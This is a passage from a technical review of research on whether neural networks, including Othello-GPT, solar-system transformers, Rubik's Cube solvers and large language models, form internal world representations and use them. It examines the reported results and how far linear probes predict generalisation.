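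The result can be consistent with linear probes that decode Othello boards with over 99% accuracy, because such a probe learns from many more examples and its labels are the contents of the squares, so its training singles out the directions that encode the board. Training on random labels doesn't single out the board in this way. The synthetic Othello-GPT's near-perfect record under forced detours doesn't conflict with the result either, since the model is still doing the task it was trained for. A network could use an encoding of the board to choose moves, yet rely on something else when it learns arbitrary labels. The results also come from different networks, a 12-layer transformer here and the eight-layer Othello-GPT.

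### Counting discs

Vafa and colleagues got different results when they fine-tuned the same kinds of network on more natural tasks. The networks had to answer three questions about the current board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for networks that started with random weights and for pretrained ones.

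| Network | More discs | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 → 79.2 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 81.6 → 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 → 90.1 | 86.4 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 → 95.6 | 85.5 → 96.5 | 96.7 → 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6 → 93.7 | 88.8 → 93.1 | 95.2 → 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 → 97.0 | 89.1 → 97.6 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

Pretraining helped every network with every question. It cut the transformer's errors on the first question from 24.6% to 4.4%, as we would expect if much of the board were already available to it. The transformer therefore looks far better than an untrained network when the labels answer questions about the board, although it looks worse when the labels are random.

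Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that models with better inductive bias scores do better on these questions. They combine the two scores into one ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and give its correlation with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions. But they omit the signs, and all three correlations are negative when recalculated from the published scores.

This is largely due to the untrained RNN. Its distinguishing score of 0.990 makes the ratio's denominator tiny, so its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. Yet it is the worst or nearly the worst on all three questions. Using the amount by which the two scores together exceed 1 avoids this problem, but that measure's correlation with accuracy is still only between about 0 and 0.3. On this evidence, the inductive bias probe doesn't identify which of two models will learn a new fact about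 the board more easily.

### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

If the models don't group positions by board, they might group them by something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suggest that they group positions by the set of legal next moves, since that is all a model needs to predict random games.

To illustrate this, they took models trained on one million games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently exactly the same as on the real one.

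Two mistakes about the same square can have quite different consequences. In the position after f5 and d6, a model that left out the black disc on f5 would have the wrong board, but Black's five legal moves would stay the same because none of them depends on f5. If the model instead made that disc white, g5 and g6 would also appear legal.

A probe that counts every wrong square will raise false alarms about individual moves, even if it reads the activations perfectly. Whether a mistake is harmless also depends on the task. The real position has three discs of each colour, but if the model's representation omits the black disc on f5, White appears to lead by three to two. The model would still choose legal moves, but it would give the wrong answer about who has more discs. A good record of legal moves is therefore limited evidence of how a model will do on a new question, even about the same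 position.

To test the idea more generally, Vafa and colleagues returned to the random labels and split the pairs of different boards by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer's distinguishing score was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, although the LSTM's gap was fairly small (0.519 versus 0.610).

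The gap fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways too. A network that gave similar boards similar labels would show the same pattern. Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would help separate the two explanations. Even the boards with the same legal moves score well above 0, so the networks aren't relying on legal moves alone.

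### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, which predicted the positions of planets with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The true force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search recovered the correct law every time when it was run on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state.

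In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that has more to do with the set-up than with transformers in general. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens stood for nearby positions. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the model's learned token vectors with an *R*² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that represents positions this poorly can't work out distances accurately, and so can't work out forces.

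They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the training inputs to make the models more stable. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Predicting the next position with Newton's laws requires only the last two if the time step is short, whereas Kepler's approach fits an ellipse to the whole path.

| Past positions available | Probe *R*² for force | Probe *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
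|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A transformer can therefore encode the force, but whether it does so accurately depends on the information it has. The choice of which state to probe for also matters. The models with longer histories made better long-range predictions even though the force was harder to decode from them, so a force probe alone would have made their world models look worse.

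Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would perform better in situations far outside its training data, but they didn't test this. They also didn't fine-tune their models to predict forces from a few examples, so their reply doesn't show that a model with an easily decoded force would pass the original test. The probe score of 0.999 also needs a baseline. In their simulations the sun's position and mass never change, so the force can be calculated from the planet's current position, which the model receives directly.

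### Teaching a model the state of a cube

The comparisons so far have used whatever representation a model happened to learn. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) improved the representation and measured what happened in later training. Their transformers solved Rubik's Cubes. The input lists the colour of every square on a scrambled cube, and the model has to produce a sequence of moves that solves it. The model isn't shown the cube after each move, so it has to track the changes internally.

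They compared three ways of training:

- The model learns only to predict the moves of a shortest solution.
- The model first learns to report the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves, and then learns to predict solutions.
- The model learns both tasks at once.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each cube several times and receives a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise.

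Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from models that had been trained to report it. On the 2×2×2 cube, average probe accuracy rose from 39% without this training to 75% with a modest amount of it.

Gupta and colleagues also edited the models' activations to represent a different cube, chosen so that no move was good for both cubes. The models trained on the state were more likely to switch to a good move for the new cube, so they used more of what they had learned to represent. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, by contrast, the board became almost perfectly decodable, but illegal moves became no rarer.

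They also solved more cubes. The table gives the percentage of standard 3×3×3 cubes that each type of model solved within three moves of the minimum.

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| State first, then solutions | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Both at once | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

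Reinforcement learning added 2.2 percentage points for the models trained only on solutions, and 4.4 and 3.9 for the other two types. But relative to each type's starting level, the improvements were similar, at 15%, 19% and 15%. The other two types had most of their advantage before reinforcement learning began.

### What "can" leaves open

Gupta and colleagues then trained 41 models for each cube, varying only the amount of training on the cube's state. On the small cube, a model with no state training solved almost no cubes before or after reinforcement learning. The model with the most state training solved 12.9% before reinforcement learning and 37.7% after. Across the 41 models, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the gain from reinforcement learning.

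The relationship was much weaker on the standard cube, with a correlation of 0.35. The model without any training on the state improved from 12.1% to 18.5%, a slightly larger gain in percentage points than the model with the most such training, which improved from 38.3% to 44.4%. The correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.84 if the models with the lowest probe scores are left out. Gupta and colleagues justify leaving them out on the grounds that these models solved too few small cubes to earn rewards and had more room to improve on the standard cube. But someone choosing between models would not want to exclude the worst ones, since a probe should help to identify them.

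In this experiment, models that trained more on the state also trained more overall. A further experiment removed that advantage by dividing a fixed set of examples between learning the state and learning solutions. Models did best when about an eighth of the examples went to the state. This is the strongest evidence that learning the state helps apart from the extra training. Larger shares worked less well because they left the models too few solutions to learn from.

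It is unclear whether the better representation causes the larger gains from reinforcement learning. On the standard cube, probe accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the share of cubes a model could solve before reinforcement learning. A model that already solves more cubes also earns more rewards to learn from, so a higher starting solve rate alone could explain the gains. Researchers could test this by comparing models that start with the same solve rate but different probe accuracy.

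The puzzle, its rules and the goal were also the same in testing as in training, and only the cube positions were new. Gupta and colleagues kept almost all the positions on the way to the test cubes' solutions out of the training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

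## Language models that encode a structure but fail to use it

Language models often get information about a new situation only from the prompt, without fine-tuning to update their weights. They can still form a representation of the situation from that text, and several experiments have tested whether they can then use that representation.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed common words at random on a grid and took a random walk between neighbouring words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited, without the grid. On the example grid below, a walk might begin with apple, car, lamp, sand, math and river.

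| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | sand | math | bird |
| Row 2 | car | lamp | river | coat |
| Row 3 | phone | milk | box | cloud |
| Row 4 | chair | wing | desk | plum |

The usual meanings of these words are unrelated to the layout, so the model can learn the layout only from the walk. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 words. As the walk got longer, a two-dimensional plot of these averages began to look like the grid. The usual meanings still dominated in the early layers. When the researchers put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides of a ring, the activations for the two words were close together at the sixth layer but almost opposite around the 26th.

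*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* repeats the experiment with other models and measures the match between activations and layout in two ways. The first is the normalised Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average activation vector for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations compared with words in general. The second measure, distance correlation, correlates the distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between them on the grid, across all pairs of words. Apple is one step from car and six from plum, so its activations should be much closer to those for car than to those for plum. Distance correlation reflects the whole layout, whereas the energy measures only the relative closeness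 of neighbours.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before Llama's next-word predictions improved sharply. That timing suggests that the model must form the representation before it can predict well.

### An answer delayed by a few tokens

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* contrasts inert representations, which are encoded but unused, with deployable ones, which causally affect the model's response in a given context. A flexibly deployable representation also works in contexts other than the one that produced it.

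The researchers tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They used grids and lines, each with 16 or 25 words. In one condition, the walk formed the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, with only a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer.

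Across 1,000 arrangements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid next word when they continued directly, but struggled after the short delay. Longer walks of 1,500 words didn't solve the problem. Both measures of the encoding were about equal in the two conditions, or slightly better in the delayed one, so a score for the encoding would have predicted the same performance in both.

However, the direct continuations may not have depended on the grid either. A model can often continue a walk by finding an earlier appearance of the current word and copying what came after it. A delay could disrupt this copying, because the last token before the answer is then a formatting token instead of a word from the walk. Park and colleagues found that simple copying didn't match how Llama's accuracy rose with the length of the walk, but a model might still combine copying with some use of the grid.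 The delay experiment didn't edit the activations, so it can't show which method the models used when they succeeded.

### Two steps down

In the second task, the walk is followed by examples of a rule that maps each word to the one two rows below it. On the grid above, the examples might include apple → phone and lamp → wing. If the prompt then gives river, the answer is desk. River and desk never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model can't copy a neighbour and has to work out where the words are on the grid.

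The Gemma and OLMo models scored about 40% at best on the 16-word grid, both for this rule and for an easier rule of one step down. Picking a random neighbour of the given word would score 33.3% on the easier rule.

The two-step result is also weaker than it looks. Only eight words on a 16-word grid have another word two rows below them, and the prompt shows six of these eight pairs, which together contain 12 different words. Excluding the word in the question, that leaves three possible answers, so a model that picked at random among the words absent from the examples would be right a third of the time.

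The models did much better when the prompt listed each item's coordinates. Some then scored above 75% on the 16-word grid with both rules. They could therefore work out the rule from examples, and most of their difficulty was in inferring the layout from the walk and using it to answer.

The activations for a word matched the grid less well when the word appeared in the examples than when it appeared in the walk. This suggests that the model could encode the position of "apple" while reading the walk but fail to carry it over when "apple" appeared again in the rule, a failure that a probe on the walk alone would miss.

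### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5

The same researchers gave the task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all write out their reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so they had no trouble with the rule itself.

The researchers couldn't see the Gemini models' activations, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. Both models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but an answer could pass this test even if it put every word in the wrong place. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule linked positions, improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect. Limiting reasoning generally hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, while turning it off sometimes helped Flash considerably.

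These results don't show whether the four models represented the grid accurately but didn't use that representation, or had no accurate representation. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Demonstrations from other grids

A follow-up paper, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), shows that the failure depends partly on the prompt. Its prompts included up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question. Each contained a walk, examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer, but arranged the words differently. The demonstrations raised accuracy on all five layouts tested in all three main models, which were Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They helped even when their layout differed from the one in the question.

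An earlier attempt at this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* failed, but it used only three tasks, all with the same arrangement of words.

Matsutani and colleagues also trained a probe to place each word in a low-dimensional space, usually two-dimensional, where neighbours should lie close together. Neither the probe's ability to tell neighbours from other pairs nor the Dirichlet energy changed much as they added demonstrations. The same models could therefore do badly or much better on the same question while their grids stayed about equally decodable.

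Adding demonstrations did change where the activations represented the grid. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations couldn't read it from prompts without them. The words in the rule examples also matched the grid more closely, whereas the earlier experiment had found information being lost between the two.

To test whether the models used the grid more when the prompt contained demonstrations, the researchers erased the directions that the probe relied on. They retrained the probe and repeated the erasure 20 times, because a single pass could leave copies of the information elsewhere. As a control, they erased random directions of the same number and size. Erasing the grid reduced the probability of the correct answer, relative to this control, by a larger amount when the prompt contained demonstrations.

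Better use of the grid is probably only part of the explanation. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that models can also learn shortcuts from the demonstrations, such as eliminating words that have already appeared. The erasure test is evidence that models don't rely on elimination alone, but random directions are a fairly weak control. Removing any other information useful for the task might also do more damage than removing random directions.

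### Representations that degrade on unfamiliar text

In these experiments, the grid remained decodable when the models failed. A different kind of failure occurs when unfamiliar input damages the representation itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested for this with true and false statements. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and four sets of questions.

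They made the statements less familiar by adding typos or stray punctuation, reversing the word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *P*(*u*ᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Perplexity is high when the model gives the text a low probability. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's phrases appeared in that data.

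Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set, so a lower score can't be due only to an old probe using the wrong direction. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

On a set of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 before any changes. The scores fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a nonlinear one, where 0 would mean that unfamiliarity made no difference. The slope was −0.64 for the model's own judgements, which were measured by asking it directly whether each statement was true and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers.

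The scores also fell on the other three sets, most steeply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The sizes of the slopes are only approximate, however, because the paper gives −1.76 for MMLU in one analysis and −0.53 in another, using the same model and kind of probe.

Performance on familiar text poorly predicted which representations would last. Probe scores fell about as fast on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set. Scores started high for both world history and sociology questions, then dropped sharply for world history and stayed high for sociology. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of the models compared, with a slope of −1.53, while Gemma 3 4B was almost flat at −0.07.

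Two kinds of change did not fit the pattern. Translation lowered the scores without making the text less probable, and negating the statements had little effect on the nonlinear probe. In earlier research, by contrast, probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. The model seems to have kept the information, and the earlier probes seem to have used the wrong method to extract it.

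Some of the decline may be unavoidable. Enough typos can make a name unrecognisable, which lowers the best score anyone could get from the text. The probes also read each statement at its last token, and reversing the word order changes which token that is. Haller and colleagues note that some of their changes are artificial, so the slopes don't measure how much ordinary rewording would matter.

### Spatial information that fades before the answer

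A representation can also weaken between the middle of the network and its output. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions about the relative positions of objects, the direction someone faces after several turns, and the final coordinates after a series of moves. The models had to answer in a single token, without written reasoning.

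In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the *R*² of a probe for relative position reached 0.37 at layer 19, then fell sharply towards the last layers. The probe for coordinates followed the same pattern, although the paper gives its peak as 0.25 in one place and 0.40 in another. A linear probe failed at every layer to recover the direction someone was facing. The model's accuracy on the English questions was 49% for relative position, 28% for direction and 62% for coordinates.

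An and colleagues conclude that the model builds spatial information but integrates it only weakly into its answers. The fading in later layers is weak evidence for this on its own, because a model no longer needs a position once it has used it to choose an answer. In Karvonen's chess models, the board was also easiest to decode some layers before the end, although nearly all their moves were legal. The interventions are also consistent with the model having used the position before the last layers. Replacing the activations at layers 14 to 18 with those for a different position shifted the answers towards that position, but replacing them at the last layers had little effect.

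The gap is clearer in Llama. Its probes did about as well as Qwen's, with an *R*² of 0.38 for relative position and 0.39 for coordinates, but it answered only 4% of the relative-position questions and 2% of the coordinate questions correctly. Guessing among a few options would score much higher, so Llama most likely failed to give its answers in the required form, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how it handles space.

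### A poor threshold or hidden knowledge

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared the information in Qwen3 models' activations with the models' answers. They gave the models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, always answered YES and so scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures left out of the probe's training.

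Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. Before answering, the model computes one score for YES and another for NO. The YES score minus the NO score, which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.887). But it was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always chose YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

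The researchers therefore moved that point. They fitted a single threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

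The probe labelled 89.8% of the conclusions correctly for the smallest model, so changing the threshold alone closed 31 of the 40 percentage points separating the model from the probe. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin very close to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less. The 8B model had a different problem, since 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO.

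Part of the probe's score came from the wording of the conclusions. With the premises removed, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, because some altered conclusions were implausible on their own. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises to some extent.

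A small gap remained even in the larger models, and it could help detect errors. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe was correct on 63.4% of them. Together with the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0%, this implies that disagreements between the probe and the model would flag about 52 of the 82 errors, along with about 30 correct answers.

Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. When the researchers told the 4B model to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for valid and A for invalid, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

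The threshold also explained less on the task closest to tracking a world state. The prompt described an ant moving around a grid and proposed a final position. The smallest model again always answered YES. For routes of two or three moves, the probe had an AUC of 0.704 but the margin only 0.587, so even the best threshold would have left the model little better than guessing. For routes of four to six moves, the probe reached only 0.581, which suggests the model had mostly failed to work out the position. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had a margin AUC of 0.799 on the ant task, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

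The answer format also matters in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), which used 80 questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' Yes or No answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

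Several of the models were strongly biased towards one answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered Yes to every question, and Mistral-7B did so for 95%, although Yes was the correct answer to only 47.5%. When Ding and Zhang instead asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B, it was right 98.8% of the time.

The probe's success is also less impressive than it seems, because Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction it had to identify was partly confounded with the question format. They wrote more questions to separate the two, and tested Qwen2.5-14B on six types with 24 questions each. The probe and the model's own Yes or No answers were both right on every question, so the gap between them disappeared.

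## How a correct representation can come from methods that do not generalise

A probe can show that a network represents the correct board state, but not how the network computed it. Two methods can give the same answer in every familiar game but different answers in unusual ones, so a network's robustness depends on its method as well as its current answer. Researchers have traced parts of Othello-GPT's method and compared methods directly on simpler tasks.

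### A rule that is usually right

In 2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda studied how the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games computes the board state. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. One of their notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces such a rule to a single neuron in the second layer.

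In standard notation, the rule is that if the last move was d1, at the top of column d, and d2 and d3 are occupied, the neuron shifts the represented contents of d2, d3 and d4 towards "theirs". This makes sense because a move at d1 often traps discs further down the column and flips them to the mover's colour. To the other player, who moves next, those discs are "theirs".

The rule goes wrong when the move at d1 traps discs only in another direction. Suppose White plays d1 and traps a black disc on e2 against a white disc on f3. Column d has black discs from d2 to d5 and nothing on d6, so White traps nothing there. Black moves next, so the discs on d2, d3 and d4 are "mine", but the rule shifts all three towards "theirs".

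The note checks the rule on 50 games. The neuron stayed inactive in the six games where d2 or d3 was still empty when a player chose d1. It was active in the other 44, and in seven of those at least one of the two squares was really "mine". In all seven, the probe read the correct colours by the fifth layer, so other parts of the network must have outweighed the neuron's mistake.

This correction is possible because a layer adds its results to the activations it receives. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the probe's score for "theirs" on a given square is

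score = Σ *a*ₙ(*p* · *v*ₙ) + contributions from the input and the attention heads

Here *p* is the probe's direction for "theirs" on that square, *a*ₙ is how active neuron *n* is, and *v*ₙ is the vector that the neuron adds when active. The probe reads only the total, so it can classify a square correctly even when several neurons' contributions are wrong, if the other terms are large enough to outweigh them.

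The evidence for this rule is detailed but narrow. The rule accounts for only 20% to 25% of one change, in which the model's representation of d3 goes from uncertain in the first layer to correct in the second. The note infers the neuron's role from its weights and activity, without switching it off to see what changes. It also tests the rule on the same 50 games used to find it.

The students found further signs of competing rules in the probe's readings, which often moved back and forth over the first few layers. However, they applied a probe trained on the seventh layer's activations to every layer, so some of the movement could come from the probe fitting the earlier layers poorly.

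The model can track which squares are occupied without such guesswork. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* finds that the input vector for a move marks its square as just played, and that some of the first layer's attention heads pass this information to later points in the game. An occupied square never becomes empty again, so this method should work in any legal game.

### Local rules that can be exact

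The students also looked at how the model computes its moves from the board. The board has 1,036 possible patterns of discs that make a move legal, counting every combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs.

They found 610 neurons that each detect patterns of this kind for a single move, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that several neurons usually support the same move.

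Each of these detectors is as local as the rule about column d, but a complete set would be exact. The 1,036 patterns cover every way a move can be legal, so a network with an accurate detector for each pattern would find the legal moves on any board, including one that no game can reach. This is consistent with the model's near-perfect response when researchers edited its board representation.

Disc colours are harder to work out with a list of patterns, because a disc's colour can depend on a long chain of earlier flips. If Othello-GPT has a weakness in unusual games, it is more likely to be in how the model computes the board than in how it determines moves from that board.

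### Moves settled before the board

In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often seems to settle its predictions before the layer where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits (groups of components that perform a particular computation). One would use the model's representation of the board, and others would use simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is on the edge or surrounded by discs of one colour.

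Occupancy alone could explain much of this. Suppose six squares are empty and five of them are legal moves. A model that gave all six the same probability would put five-sixths of its probability on legal moves without using the colour of any disc. If all six were legal, its top six predictions would match the legal moves exactly. The model represents which squares are occupied from the first layer, several layers before it represents all the colours.

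The students found neurons that could support such a method, because their activity depends mainly on how many moves the players have made. A neuron like this could raise the probability the model assigns to corner and edge moves late in the game, when they are more likely to be legal.

The model still uses its board representation in these positions, because editing the representation changes its moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may make a rough prediction from simple cues and then use the board representation to refine it in later layers.

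If so, a board probe is an unreliable guide to individual late moves. A misread colour may not affect a move that follows from occupancy, so a warning based on the probe would be a false alarm. The probe could also read the board perfectly and still miss an illegal move, if the cues favour an illegal square and the later correction is too weak to remove it.

In the first few moves of a game, the board and the legal moves sometimes both appear in the first layer. Nanda and colleagues think the model may have memorised these positions, since there are few ways for a game to begin. A perfect probe score on openings is therefore weak evidence that the model's method works later in the game.

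### Shortcuts

Othello-GPT can't track the board through a whole game in the most obvious way, by updating it after every move. A game can last 60 moves, and the model has eight layers, each of which can use only the results of earlier layers. It therefore has to combine information about many moves at once.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this problem for any process with a finite number of states and a fixed update rule,

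*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where *q*ₜ is the state after step *t*, σₜ is the input at that step and δ is the rule. Following the rule directly for *T* steps takes about *T* layers. They define a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than *T*. Shortcuts in this sense can be perfectly correct.

They prove that a shortcut always exists with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of *T*. Each input can be treated as a function that turns any starting state into a new one. The network combines neighbouring functions in pairs, then pairs the results, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 inputs, because 2⁷ is 128.

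Many processes need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For example, a single layer can tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. Some harder processes, such as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, have no such solution of manageable width unless two classes of circuit that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

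Othello-GPT can't be using the general construction. Its eight layers would allow enough rounds for 60 moves, but the construction uses vectors whose length is proportional to the number of possible states. Othello has vastly more than 512 possible boards, and 512 is the length of the model's activation vectors. The model must therefore use a more specialised method, which could be exact or approximate.

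Liu, Ash and colleagues then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same length. Typical runs were often worse. For odd and even, the best four-layer network scored 100%, but the median was 80.9%.

The successful networks failed when the inputs changed. In the odd-or-even task, half of the training inputs were ones, so a sequence of 100 almost always contained between 35 and 65 of them. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from half, and fell sharply on longer sequences. The networks probably count the ones and have memorised which of the usual counts are odd. They would then be able to count 80 ones correctly but not reliably tell whether 80 is odd or even.

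Probing for the current state on ordinary sequences would not have revealed this failure, because these networks are trained to output the state and do so almost perfectly. To predict the failure, a researcher would need to know that the network had computed a count as an intermediate step, and which counts had occurred in training.

The failure comes from the method the transformers learned, and different training can avoid it. When Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to write down the state after each input and to give more weight to recent tokens, accuracy stayed perfect in both kinds of test. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state at every step, also stayed perfectly accurate.

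*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels by what a program does with a variable: set it once, overwrite it with a given value, update it from its own previous value, or set it from another variable, as when two variables swap values. Transformers trained on these tasks failed to generalise to longer sequences even at the first level, and could not learn the fourth even at the lengths they trained on. Recurrent networks generalised fully on the first three.

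Leading models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families did well on the first two levels. Their accuracy on the other two fell steeply as sequences got longer and was close to zero on the hardest problems.

### Two methods for one task

Models that learn the same task in different ways provide the clearest evidence that the method matters. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of up to 100.

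Some of the models learned an "associative algorithm", which resembles the pairwise shortcut above. The first layer combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, the second combines the results, and each further layer doubles the length of the sequence covered.

Other models started with something simpler, whether the rearrangements amount to an odd or even number of swaps, which is called their parity. If the objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Any even number of swaps leads to ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. These models worked out parity in their early layers, then used a version of the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining orders.

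Li, Guo and Andreas used two probes to tell the methods apart, one for the current order and one for parity.

| | Associative | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the current order | Improves rapidly with depth | Improves rapidly with depth |
| Probe for parity | Succeeds only at the last layer, or never | Succeeds from the early layers |
| On sequences that are too long | Order and parity fail at the same length | Order fails first, parity later |

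The researchers confirmed the difference by copying activations from one run of a model into another. In the models that used parity, copying the activations for part of a sequence at the middle layers could restore some information about the correct order without restoring its parity. They caution that the actual mechanisms are probably more complicated than either description.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about their training length, and beyond that their accuracy dropped steeply. The associative models generally remained accurate on longer sequences than the models that used parity. In a smaller experiment, five GPT-2 models all tracked the objects perfectly after training on sequences of 25. Without further training, the two associative models could handle sequences of 50, but the three that used parity could not.

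A probe for the current order would have given all five the same score on familiar sequences. But the comparison may be slightly circular, because in later experiments the researchers classified models by how their errors changed with sequence length, without waiting for the full probe results.

Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, since training the same model on the same data in a different order could change the result. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods, while Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had first trained on text and the parity method if they had not. Model size made little difference. Training a model to predict parity first reliably made it learn the parity method.

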